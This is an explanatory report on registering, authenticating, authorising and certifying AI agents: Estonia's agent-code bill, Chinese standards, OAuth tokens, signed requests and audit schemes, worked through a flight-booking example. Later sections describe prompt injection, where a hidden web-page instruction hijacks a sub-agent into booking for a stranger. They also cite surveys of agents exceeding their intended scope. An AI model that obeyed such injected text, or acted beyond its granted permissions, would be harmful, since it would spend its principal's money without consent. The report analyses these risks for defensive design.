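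Estonia's economy ministry first planned to let both individuals and companies register several agents each. The bill it sent out for comment in October was narrower. By late October, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays the public broadcaster ERR, only individuals would be able to register at first, and only one agent each. The government would see how that worked before going further.

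The limit matters little if the code identifies the owner's second identity, as in Ilves's version, because one code then covers any number of agents. If the code identifies a single agent, a person with ten agents can register only one and has to run the other nine without a code, as before. In either case, leaving out companies is the bigger loss, because it would delay one of the clearest uses for the code, bookkeeping software that files a company's taxes.

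The ministry allowed 12 days for consultation. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised the bill while the other ministries did not comment, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости. By the deadline, the State Chancellery had approved the draft, but no ministry or other government body had.

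The most damaging response came from Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that adopting it unchanged could be dangerous, and advised the ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told ERR that registration alone does not make an agent secure. He said the agent would also need a way to log in and sign that is about as strong as an Estonian ID card. If owners gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, the country's overall security could fall.

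The flight example illustrates Ansper's worry. At present, a thief needs the traveller's card and PINs to act as the traveller in Estonian systems. If the traveller grants wide powers to an agent that logs in with a password stored on a laptop, the thief needs only the laptop. The new code therefore gives thieves a second way in, which they will use if it is the weaker one.

Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. Her reply answers the fear that Estonia was about to recognise robots as persons, but not Ansper's objection, because a thief who controls the agent's login can misuse its powers whatever the law calls the code.

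Vahtras also argued for state involvement with the example of people who give agents their credit card details to find and buy cheaper flights. The risk is real, but a code in a state register does little to reduce it. The traveller can register the agent and still give it the card number, and a foreign airline has no particular reason to check an Estonian register before selling a ticket. The code would be more useful in Estonia's own public services, which already share a numbering system and a way of recording mandates.

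On 12 November 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). The stated purpose is to show whether a person or that person's agent took an action, and to make sure that the agent's actions are safe, under control and traceable to a particular person. Supporters called the plan a bold step, and critics called it a PR stunt (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). Parliament still has to pass the bill and has little time, because Estonia holds an election in March 2027 and any bill the outgoing parliament leaves unfinished will lapse.

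The institutions that would have to read the codes are on a slower timetable. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a €1 million project running from May 2026 to April 2028, covers how a public service can check whom an agent represents and what it may do. The project treats reading information, taking an action and getting a person's approval or signature separately. An agent that may fetch the traveller's tax records would not automatically be allowed to change them, and one that may fill in a tax return might still need the traveller to sign it. The project is due to test this on one complete service. If parliament passes the bill quickly, Estonians could hold agent codes well before most public offices know how to use them, and for a year or two the critics who talk of a PR stunt would have a point.

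### China's identity codes

China's plan is to give agents themselves identity codes from a central allocation system. The plan is set out in GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven national guidance documents, which also covers the credentials that go with the codes, from issue to cancellation.

In the titles of Chinese national standards, GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z a guidance document. The series is not mandatory, so a developer who ignores it breaks no law. Making the identity code mandatory would require a further step, such as a mandatory standard or a regulator's order. The Implementation Opinions of May 2026 mention only exploring registration platforms.

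Central allocation ensures that no two agents have the same code, and a shop that receives a code knows where to look it up. However, whoever runs the allocation system can also refuse an agent a code or withdraw it. As long as the code is voluntary, a refused agent loses some credibility. If the code became mandatory, the agent would lose the whole Chinese market, and its developer would want to know the grounds for refusal and where to appeal. These questions are less pressing in Estonia, because the code would go to a resident whom the state has already identified.

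### Borrowing from domain names, banks and companies

Other designs adapt existing registers. The Agent Name Service, a 2025 proposal, is modelled on the domain name system, which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers need. A developer picks a structured name that includes the agent's provider, function and version. A registration authority checks the application, and a certificate authority then issues a certificate that binds the name to a cryptographic key. Another agent can look up the name, get a signed reply with the registered agent's current address, and check the certificate before connecting.

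Because the name includes the version, the booking site can tell when the flight agent's developer has replaced version 2 with version 3. A number identifying the person would not show that change. But the design mainly helps agents find each other, so it is more useful for a hotel's booking agent, which customers need to reach, than for a traveller's agent, which visits sites but never receives visitors.

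It is also only an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it lapses after about six months unless someone updates it. The IETF has not adopted this one as a standard.

Banks use a register with far more institutional backing. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, other firms struggled to work out which of its many subsidiaries owed them money, and governments agreed on a worldwide system of 20-character codes for companies and other organisations. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. Anyone can look up a code and see the organisation's official name, address and, in many cases, parent company. Organisations have to renew their entries every year.

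GLEIF has added a signed version, the verifiable legal entity identifier, or vLEI. GLEIF approves issuers, and an approved issuer checks a company and gives it a credential containing its code. Further credentials name the people who may act for the company and their roles. A recipient can check each signature back to GLEIF. A company could use the same chain for an agent by signing a credential for the one that buys its flights, much as it might for an employee in the travel office.

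The vLEI handles the applicant check for companies better than a new register could, since the work is largely done already. It doesn't show whether the agent is any good, and a private traveller can't get one, because the codes are for organisations and for people acting in business. It would therefore cover the companies that Estonia's bill leaves out for now, but not the private individuals the bill allows.

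Company law offers a more ambitious model, because in most countries a company doesn't exist until it is registered. From then on it can own property, sign contracts and go to court. In return it must give an address for legal papers, name its directors and file yearly documents, and the registrar can strike it off if it stops doing so.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) proposed a national register for large AI models, at a time when few people used agents. Such a register would be short and easy to supervise, but every agent built on the same model would share one entry, so an airline couldn't use it to find out whose agent it was dealing with. Legal scholars including Gillian Hadfield, Noam Kolt and Kevin Werbach have since looked to company law for ways to register the agents themselves.

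Rules for AI agents could copy company law in two ways. The milder version copies only the filing requirements, so an agent's sponsor (a person or company) files a name and an address for legal papers and remains fully responsible for whatever the agent does. The stronger version would make the agent, or a legal shell around it, an entity that can hold money and be sued itself.

The stronger version can leave victims worse off. A company's owners can usually lose only what they put into it, and an Estonian private company can start with one cent of share capital. If the flight agent were a limited-liability entity of this kind and held only the traveller's €400, an airline with a €5,000 claim against it could recover at most €400. Today the airline could sue whoever put the agent to use. Lawmakers could require insurance or a minimum deposit, but that would make registration expensive for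 the student with a home-built agent. The mild version avoids this problem and gives the airline nearly everything it wants from a register.

### Who pays when a registered agent makes a mistake

Courts can hold people liable for software without any register. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nearly every US state also has a law that allows software to form a binding contract that no human has reviewed.

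The passenger knew where to send a claim because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. When an unknown agent arrives at a booking site from a rented server, a victim with a valid claim may have nobody to send it to. A register supplies a name and an address. If updates are well recorded, it also shows who was responsible for the agent on the day of the mistake, which matters if the agent has changed hands since.

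A register can also record what an agent is authorised to do. Suppose the flight agent has a €400 limit but buys a €900 ticket. If the booking site could have looked up the limit and didn't, the airline has a weak case for making the traveller pay the difference. If the limit appears nowhere, the airline may argue that the traveller let the agent appear to have full authority, and in many legal systems that argument can succeed. Estonia's mandates would help the traveller, at least with parties that can read them.

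But a register entry does not establish who should bear the loss. The traveller chose the agent, the deployer set its permissions, the developer wrote its instructions and the model maker trained the model that misread the fare. The traveller's name is the one in the register, so a victim will naturally turn to the traveller first, even if a malicious web page took control of the agent and the traveller did nothing wrong.

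Product liability law covers only some of the losses an agent can cause. The EU's new rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They let a person claim against the manufacturer of a defective product for injury, damaged property or destroyed data. They don't cover an unwanted €390 ticket to the wrong airport, so the traveller would have to rely on a contract with the deployer or on consumer law.

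Legislators could give the register more force with a rule like the one many countries apply to cars, where the registered keeper has to pay a speeding fine or name the driver. The person registered for an agent would have to pay the airline, then recover the money from the developer or deployer if either was at fault. This would spare the airline a long investigation into who caused the mistake, but it would be hard on a traveller who has to sue a foreign software company over €390, and it would discourage people from registering. For consumer agents, it may be better to name the deployer in the register for claims and the traveller for questions of authority.

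### The privacy objection

A register of agents is also a list of people, with some indication of what they use software for. If the traveller's agent shows the same number to an airline, a clinic and a recruitment agency, the three could compare records and work out, without access to the register, that one person is flying to a job interview and has a medical condition. Anyone with access to the register would also learn the person's name.

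Estonia's personal codes already have part of this problem, and the country has tolerated it because the law and the need for a card and PINs limit what others can do with a code. An agent code from a visibly separate series would also show the recipient that software is acting, and a shop might use that to charge more or turn the agent away.

The usual response to privacy objections is to record who is responsible without making the record public. For years, anyone could look up the name, address and phone number of most people who had registered a domain name, and spammers used these details. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, the industry hid most of them and required people with a reason to see them to apply for access. Investigators have complained about the delays ever since. In 2022, the EU's highest court also struck down public access to registers of companies'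 real owners, ruling that it intruded too much on privacy.

A register for agents could confirm to the booking site that a verified person is responsible for the agent and will receive any complaint, without giving the person's name. The operator of the register would pass complaints on and disclose the name only to a court or the police. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a similar Chinese design. The traveller could also use a different number at each site, so that the airline and the clinic cannot use it to match their records. The operator would still be able to identify the traveller, because it has to know which numbers belong together.

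So the operator needs oversight as well. Estonia has a data tracker, separate from the agent code bill, that lets residents see which state bodies have looked at their personal data. The government wants to extend it from 22 databases to about 300, including police databases, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The justice minister credits it with exposing several cases of misuse and even a cyberattack. If the tracker covered the register of agent codes, a traveller could find out that an official had looked up the agent without good reason. It would be a check on curious officials more than on the security services, because people under surveillance would learn of a lookup only after the proceedings had ended.

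These measures answer the objection reasonably well in a country with independent courts. They are much weaker where the authority that may ask for a name is the one the person has reason to fear. A journalist there who uses an agent to collect documents is safer staying off the register, and mandatory registration would take that choice away.

### People who will not register

A fraudster who uses an agent to send a million scam emails will either not register it or register it in someone else's name. Critics conclude that a register burdens honest users and fails to identify the people it was meant to catch.

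American telephone rules offer a test of this argument. Since 2021, most phone companies have had to sign the caller's number on internet-based calls so that the recipient's company can check it. Many robocallers obtained valid numbers and kept calling. But the regulator also requires phone companies to file their details and a plan for stopping illegal calls in a database, and other companies may not accept calls directly from one that isn't listed. In August 2025, the regulator cut more than 1,200 companies off from the rest of the network by removing them from the database for deficient filings.

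The database worked even if robocallers didn't register, because the companies that carried their calls faced a consequence for being unlisted. A register of agents could work the same way if banks and booking sites treated unregistered agents differently, for example by letting them search for fares but not pay, though it would not stop the scam emails.

Getting started is harder. A booking site that turns away unregistered agents when almost nobody has registered loses customers to its competitors, and travellers won't bother to register their agents while every site admits unregistered ones. A government can get adoption started by requiring the code in its own services first, and Estonia is well placed to do that. The airline would probably require the code once its bank did.

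Even then, some criminals will pay people to lend their names, as they already do to open bank accounts, or will hijack an agent that an honest person has registered. A register makes borrowing names more expensive, because each name works only until the first serious complaints arrive. It can't detect a hijacked agent, because the agent's registration number and owner are genuine, and the owner may not know about the hijacking.

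## How an agent proves who sent it and what it may do

Any site can copy the flight agent's registration number, so before selling a ticket, the airline needs stronger evidence that the request comes from the agent it names and that the traveller has allowed this agent to spend up to €400. Software companies have produced such evidence for years, for people who log in and for programs that call other programs. Most proposals for agents combine the same methods in new ways.

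### From login to ticket

Suppose the traveller has an account with an identity provider that the airline accepts. The purchase then takes five steps:

1. The agent sends the traveller to the provider's own login page. The traveller logs in there, so the agent never sees the password.
2. The provider shows what the agent is asking for, which is permission to buy one ticket for at most €400 within 24 hours. The traveller agrees.
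3. The provider gives the agent a token, a short signed file that names the traveller and the agent and lists the limits.
4. The agent finds a fare of €380 and sends the airline an order with the token attached. It signs the order with its own private key.
5. The airline checks the agent's signature, the provider's signature, the limits and the expiry time, and sells the ticket.

The first three steps follow OAuth, which lets software use an account within limits and without the password. OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, adds a signed statement of who logged in. Agents that connect through MCP use a stricter version, OAuth 2.1, which also protects the handover of the token. The agent picks a random number at the start and sends the provider only a hash of it, a fingerprint from which nobody can work out the number. To collect the token, the agent has to present both the provider's one-time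 code and the number, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.

The provider also needs to know which agent it is dealing with. MCP's original approach let any program register itself and receive a client number. South criticises this because nothing ties the number to a developer or company. Under a newer proposal, the developer publishes a description of the agent at a web address, where the provider looks it up.

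Step 2 assumes that the traveller is awake. If the only remaining flight at three in the morning costs €410, the agent needs fresh permission. The Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard lets the agent ask the provider, which sends a prompt with the details to the traveller's phone. The agent can do other work until the answer arrives. This is fine for one flight, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with agents that need approvals all day. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026, compares the danger of frequent prompts to a known attack in which thieves send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim taps "allow" to make them stop.

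### What the token contains

The table shows a simplified token for the purchase. The abbreviations are the field names in JSON Web Tokens, a common format.

| Field | In the flight example | What the airline does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | The identity provider's web address | Checks that it accepts this provider, and finds the provider's public key |
| Subject (sub) | The traveller's account number | Records whose authority the agent is using |
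| Actor (act) | The agent's identifier | Records which agent placed the order |
| Audience (aud) | The airline's web address | Refuses a token meant for another company |
| Permission | Buy one ticket, at most €400 | Compares it with the order |
| Expiry (exp) | 18:00 tomorrow | Refuses the token after that time |
| Key (cnf) | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | Checks that the matching private key signed the order |
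| Signature | Computed by the provider from everything above | Detects any change, such as €400 to €4,000 |

The main difference from what many agents do today is that the token lists the subject and the actor separately. An agent that logs in with the traveller's password is impersonating the traveller, and the airline's records will list the traveller as the buyer. With both names in the token, the records show that the agent bought the ticket on the traveller's behalf. That matters in a dispute, and it lets the airline block a faulty agent without blocking its owner.

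Classic OAuth permissions are short labels, such as "read calendar", and have no natural place for a price. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request permissions with structured details, including amounts. Both sides must interpret those details the same way. If the provider thinks the €400 limit includes baggage fees and the airline thinks it doesn't, the agent can spend €440 with a valid token even if everyone acts in good faith.

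A signature also doesn't show whether a token has already been used, so the airline has to record which tokens it has accepted. Otherwise, the agent could use the same token to buy a second ticket. The audience field stops the agent from using that token with another airline, but an agent with one token for each of five airlines could buy five tickets. The provider can prevent this by issuing a token for searching first, then a single token for buying once the agent has chosen a flight. It may also issue a series of short-lived tokens instead of one that lasts 24 hours, so that a thief has less time to use a stolen one.

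The key field also protects against theft. Without it, the token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. NIST warns that companies leave such tokens and API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone with access can copy them. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent uses its private key to sign the address and time of every request, which a thief who has only the token can't do. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on protecting tokens. They are not specific to agents, but an agent that carries tokens between many tools and websites has more places to lose them than a person with one browser.

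### Signed web requests

A booking site may want to know whose software is visiting long before anyone buys anything. A simpler use of signatures can show this without a login or token. HTTP Message Signatures is a general standard for signing parts of a web request, and an IETF working group is developing Web Bot Auth, a set of rules for applying that standard to automated traffic. Visa's scheme for shopping agents also relies on signed requests.

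*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the working group's current draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. In the draft, an agent adds three lines to its request: the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address where the agent's operator publishes its public keys. The signature should expire within 24 hours, and in the draft's example it lasts about three. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature, and from then on can recognise, limit or block that address. The operator can replace its keys and the site will still recognise it, because the address stays the same.

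The minimum version of this signature has to cover the name of the site but not the page or the content of the request. Anyone who obtains one signed request, for instance from a server's log, can reuse the signature for any other page on that site until it expires. An order normally carries the passenger's name and the price in its body, which the signature covers only if the agent adds a fingerprint of the body. Meunier and Major leave the fingerprint optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but an airline that takes orders from agents should require it.

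The method ties an agent's requests to a web address in a way that nobody else can forge. It proves less than a passport, which is how South describes it, because anyone can set up an address and publish a key there. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether it has permission for what it is asking. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon the address and start again with a new one. The draft is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, and it seems well designed for that purpose.

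It may also be the only one of these standards that covers agents working through a browser. Such an agent clicks the same buttons as a person, often while the traveller is logged in, and the airline's system never requires a token. A signature on the web request at least shows that software is clicking. South worries that sites may end up serving signed agents and turning away anonymous visitors.

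### Identity for running software

These checks depend on the right program holding the agent's private key. A company that runs thousands of short-lived agents can't have an employee give each one a key. If it stores the keys in a file, any program that can read the file can pose as the flight agent.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) solves this problem inside a company's own systems. A supervising program on each machine examines a newly started program before giving it a credential. It can check which user account the program runs under, which cloud machine it is on, and whether the fingerprint of its software package matches the registered one. If everything fits, the program receives a short-lived credential that renews automatically. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production.

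The method depends on controlling the machines. The deployer can inspect its own servers, but the airline can't and must rely on the deployer's account of the results. A traveller who runs OpenClaw on a laptop has no supervising program. So in the flight purchase, only the deployer and the identity provider use SPIFFE, to help confirm that the program asking for a token is the flight agent.

### Certificates with trust levels

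Websites prove their names with X.509 certificates. A company called a certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a web address, then signs the certificate, a file that links the address to a public key. Browsers carry a list of authorities they accept, so a traveller can connect securely to an airline's website on the first visit.

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending these certificates to agents. The certificate would name the organisation that owns the agent, list the actions the agent may take, and give the agent a trust level from L0 to L4. Each level includes the actions of the levels below it.

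| Level | Name | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Unknown | Read, list, monitor |
| L1 | Registered | Search, summarise, notify |
| L2 | Verified | Create, update, send messages |
| L3 | Trusted | Pay, purchase, transfer money |
| L4 | Critical | Delete, deploy, make large payments, always with a person's approval |

The flight agent would need L3 to buy a ticket, and a sub-agent that only compares fares would need L1. These levels are easy to understand, and an airline could apply them on an agent's first visit. But the certificate has no field for an amount, so it can't include the €400 limit, and it can't restrict the agent to one ticket. It is also designed for agents owned by organisations. At best, it could show the airline what kind of agent is making the request, and the airline would still need a token to check what this traveller currently allows.

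The levels also leave room for mistakes. The certificate authority checks the organisation but doesn't have to check that the listed actions make sense for the agent. If the list is empty, the agent may do everything its level allows, although Sharif advises against this. The draft's sample certificate, for a purchasing agent at Samsung Electronics, has level L2 but lists "purchase" and "approve_po" (approving a purchase order) among its actions. Both need L3, so a supplier that followed the draft's rules would have to refuse the agent's orders. Busy administrators could easily make the same mistake. Software that doesn't recognise the new field might also accept the certificate and ignore the limits. The specification is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, and it expires in January 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

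### Giving a sub-agent less

Suppose the flight agent starts a sub-agent to compare fares. The sub-agent needs only permission to search, for perhaps ten minutes. The quickest solution for a programmer is to pass on the full token, along with the key if the token requires one. This works as long as nothing goes wrong, but it gives the sub-agent every permission the token grants.

The sub-agent reads pages from dozens of unfamiliar websites. One of them contains hidden text telling any visiting agent to book a particular flight in a stranger's name. With the full token, the sub-agent can do so, and the airline sees a genuine token for a purchase under €400. The airline's records attribute the order to the flight agent, which never placed it. Copies of the token may also remain in the sub-agent's memory and logs for the rest of the 24 hours. If the sub-agent had held a search-only token, the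 airline would have refused the order.

The narrow token limits what the sub-agent can do itself, but a malicious page can still cause it to report that a fraudulent website has the cheapest fare. The flight agent may then buy the ticket there with its full authority.

An agent can obtain a token with narrower permissions for a sub-agent in two ways. The first is OAuth Token Exchange, in which the agent sends its own token to the identity provider and requests the narrower one. The provider can refuse any request for wider permissions and can count the tokens it has issued. But the provider has to be reachable, and every new sub-agent has to wait for its response.

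Other token formats, such as macaroons, let the holder add limits without contacting anyone. The issuer starts from a secret key K and uses a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A simplified chain looks like this:

- The issuer computes t₀ = H(K, "traveller's flight agent") and gives t₀ to the agent.
- The agent computes t₁ = H(t₀, "search only").
- The agent computes t₂ = H(t₁, "expires at 14:10") and gives the sub-agent t₂ and the list of limits.

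Anyone who knows K can repeat the calculation from the list and check whether the result is t₂. If the sub-agent deletes "search only" from the list, the result no longer matches. To produce a matching value, the sub-agent would need t₀, which it can't work out from t₂. It can still add another limit and pass on an even weaker token. But to check the result, the airline would need the issuer's secret key or would have to ask the issuer. Biscuit, a newer format, avoids this by using public keys.

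Both methods prevent any single sub-agent from having more authority than its parent, but they don't limit what ten sub-agents do together. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) builds a shared budget into the cryptography. To allow 20 messages, an agent takes a random number and applies a function like H to it 20 times, and its owner signs the final result. With each message, the agent must reveal the value one step further back in the chain, which the recipient can check by applying the function again. After 20 messages, the agent has no values left to reveal. An agent that coordinates several others also gets an overall budget for the group.

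MAGIQ limits contacts, sessions, messages and time, but not money, and it depends on a central provider that follows the rules. Its signatures are meant to withstand quantum computers, a property that will soon matter for every method in this section because NIST's draft transition plan would phase out the signature algorithms in common use today from 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

Tracing authority through longer chains of agents is mostly an unsolved problem. If the flight agent asks a travel company's agent, which asks a hotel's agent, which asks a payment agent, the last company needs to trace the request back to the traveller. Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed protocol that can prove who authorised what at the third or fourth step. The companies also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. A computer can't determine whether "fare_lookup" in one system is narrower than "search"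 in another unless somebody has written down how the two relate. A proposed IETF architecture for agent identity addresses some of these problems, but as of April its security section had not been written.

### Whether old standards are enough

In a February 2026 concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues asked for views on these questions, including whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how to give an agent the least authority it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to prove afterwards that a person approved an action. Their candidate standards included OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, as well as SCIM, which companies use to create and delete accounts across many systems.

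The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a November talk by Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did. NIST plans to demonstrate working solutions at its cybersecurity centre.

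In its August post, NIST recommends building on existing standards and blames most of the trouble on old bad habits: sharing passwords, keeping keys that never expire, granting overly broad access, and asking people to approve too much. NIST wants companies to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. A second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

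There is good evidence that these bad habits are common. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% said their organisations ran agents on shared service accounts, and 31% said theirs let agents work under a person's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) also reports that 68% couldn't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But organisations that let agents use staff accounts would probably struggle to tell the two apart.

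Otsuka and colleagues, who want a new design for agents, think better habits won't be enough. Login systems for people are built for a user who has one body that is hard to copy, works in sessions that begin and end, and is present to give consent. An agent can run as hundreds of identical copies with the same credential, may keep no memory between tasks, and may act hours after its principal last looked at a screen. It can also respond differently to the same input, so a check at enrolment is weak evidence of how it will behave a week later.

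These differences are real, but they don't all require new standards. SPIFFE already distinguishes running copies of the same program, and CIBA covers absent users. South makes a more useful distinction. Existing standards suit an agent that stays inside one organisation with its user present, but work less well for one that crosses between organisations, works unattended or hands tasks to other agents. They also offer no good way to handle an agent that serves several people at once, such as one in a family's group chat whose members have different spending limits.

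NIST's project is on the easier side of this line because it focuses on agents inside organisations. NIST acknowledged in its August post that consumer agents are harder, because a business can't control them and may not be able to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance is in the early stages of exploring ways to give agents credentials tied to a user's identity. The flight purchase is on the harder side, and the main thing missing is agreement between companies. OAuth, signed requests and token exchange could handle most of it if the airline accepted the traveller's identity provider and both sides described a ticket limit in the same way.

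### Valid authority and faithful action

Even if companies agreed, the most serious weakness would remain. A valid token shows that the traveller authorised the agent to buy a ticket, but not that the agent is doing what the traveller asked. If a malicious web page hijacks a flight agent, the agent still passes every check the airline makes.

Hijacking of this kind is hard to measure, partly because it looks like normal use. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from government cybersecurity agencies, describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts while the audit logs appear legitimate. Surveys give only indirect evidence. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended scope, and another of its surveys (2026) found that 65%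 had had an incident involving agents within a year. An agent can exceed its scope without an attacker being involved, because of a vague instruction or a careless setting.

People with valid credentials can also be tricked into misusing them. A fraudster can talk a travel clerk into buying the wrong ticket with a genuine company card, and no identity system has ever prevented that. But one hidden sentence on a popular website can reach thousands of agents in an afternoon, and each may act on it before its owner notices.

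Otsuka and colleagues review the technical remedies and find that none closes the gap. Secure hardware can prove that nobody has altered an agent's code, but a hijacked agent runs unaltered code. A formal list of forbidden actions can block only the damage its author foresaw. SpruceID, an identity company that commented on NIST's paper, compares the problem to people holding a photograph up to a face scanner. Designers of face recognition expect such attempts and use several layers of protection because no single layer is enough. For agents, SpruceID recommends narrow permissions, monitoring, and signatures that trace each action to a responsible party.

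The token could protect the traveller further by specifying the route, the date and the passenger's name as well as the €400 limit. The airline would then refuse to issue a ticket in a stranger's name, even if the agent had been hijacked, because the order would not match the token. A malicious page could still steer the agent towards the worst flight on the permitted route and date.

South suggests that an AI model could translate the traveller's instruction into these fields and that the traveller could approve the result. If the agent's own model does this, an error in interpreting the instruction may end up in the signed token unless the traveller spots it on the approval screen. The protection also depends on how much the traveller decides in advance. An instruction such as "Vienna to Lisbon on 14 May for Anna Berger" gives the airline plenty to check. If the instruction is "somewhere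 warm in May", the token can hold little more than a price and a passenger, so the airline cannot tell whether Anna Berger wanted to go to Lisbon.

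## Testing and certifying agents

Signatures and tokens can't show the airline how easily a malicious web page could hijack the flight agent, or how often the agent buys a ticket to the wrong airport. Finding out takes testing, and the airline can't test every agent that visits its site, so it might rely on an assessor's certificate. How much the airline learns from the certificate depends mostly on what the assessor looked at.

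### What a certificate can be about

| Object | What the assessor examines | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's management | Policies, staff duties, records of risks | A well-run company sells an agent that misreads fares |
| The model | Its answers and actions in standard tests | The developer's instructions or tools add a fault that the model alone did not have |
| The agent with its tools | Its code, settings and behaviour | The deployer gives it a tool that the assessor never saw |
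| One deployment | The agent with its actual permissions, data and users | The booking site redesigns its checkout the following week |

The airline would learn the most from a test of the actual deployment, but that test would also cost the most per agent and go out of date soonest. One management certificate can cover a company's whole product range for three years, which is probably why companies adopted that kind first.

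### Four schemes, from application to renewal

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from December 2023 for how an organisation manages its AI work. To get a certificate, the flight agent's developer decides which products and offices it will cover, writes the policies and risk assessments that the standard requires, and audits itself. Then it hires a certification body, whose auditors read the documents and return later to interview staff and check a sample of records. They look for evidence that the company has assessed the risk of wrong purchases and put somebody in charge of it, but they don't have to test the agent by having it book a flight. They list shortcomings for the company to correct, then come back for a shorter audit in each of the next two years and a full one before renewal.

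AIUC-1 is a standard for certifying the agent itself, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a company with many agents usually starts with the riskiest. AIUC's staff compare the company's documents and safeguards with the standard and help it close the gaps. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, says an accredited auditor reviews production code, settings and logs, and the agent has to withstand thousands of hostile prompts. After that, testers attack the agent again every quarter.

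AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools. A developer could submit the flight agent with its payment function switched off, and the airline would notice only by reading the certificate's scope.

STAR for AI is a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance. At level 1, a company answers a questionnaire based on the alliance's list of 243 controls for AI and publishes its answers. Nobody outside the company has to check them, although a customer can later hold the company to what it wrote. Level 2 adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and automated grading of the answers. Companies in the registry that hold an AIUC-1 certificate can add its trustmark to their entry. An airline could therefore see three badges, for STAR, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, although only the last two involve separate outside audits.

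The law requires only one of the four, conformity assessment under the EU AI Act, and only for high-risk systems. The provider of an agent that ranks job applicants checks its own documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system. An outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, checks some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. The flight agent isn't high-risk, so the airline can't expect a CE mark under the Act.

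| Scheme | Who assesses | Who pays | When someone looks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Private certification bodies, which national accreditation bodies can supervise | The organisation | Every year |
| AIUC-1 | Auditors that AIUC accredits, plus AIUC's own technical tests | The agent's vendor | Every quarter |
| STAR for AI | The company itself, with an ISO certifier at level 2 | The company | Every year |
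| EU AI Act | Usually the provider itself | The provider | After a substantial change |

The number of certificates is hard to determine. ISO doesn't certify anyone itself, and its yearly count relies on figures that certifiers volunteer. AIUC-1 can't have produced many certificates by early 2026, since a consultant's listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace mentions only one outside firm accredited to audit against it that February. More firms have joined since, and BSI, Britain's national standards body, now offers the same mix of hostile tests and audit through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The EU AI Act has led to few certificates so far because most of its high-risk duties haven't started.

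### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a laboratory wants to show that the flight agent buys the wrong ticket less than once in 1,000 purchases. Call the true failure rate p. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory looks for the highest p that would still produce a spotless record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, p, is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. A bound of 1 in 100 therefore requires about 300 runs without a failure, 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. If one run fails, the number needed for 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700.

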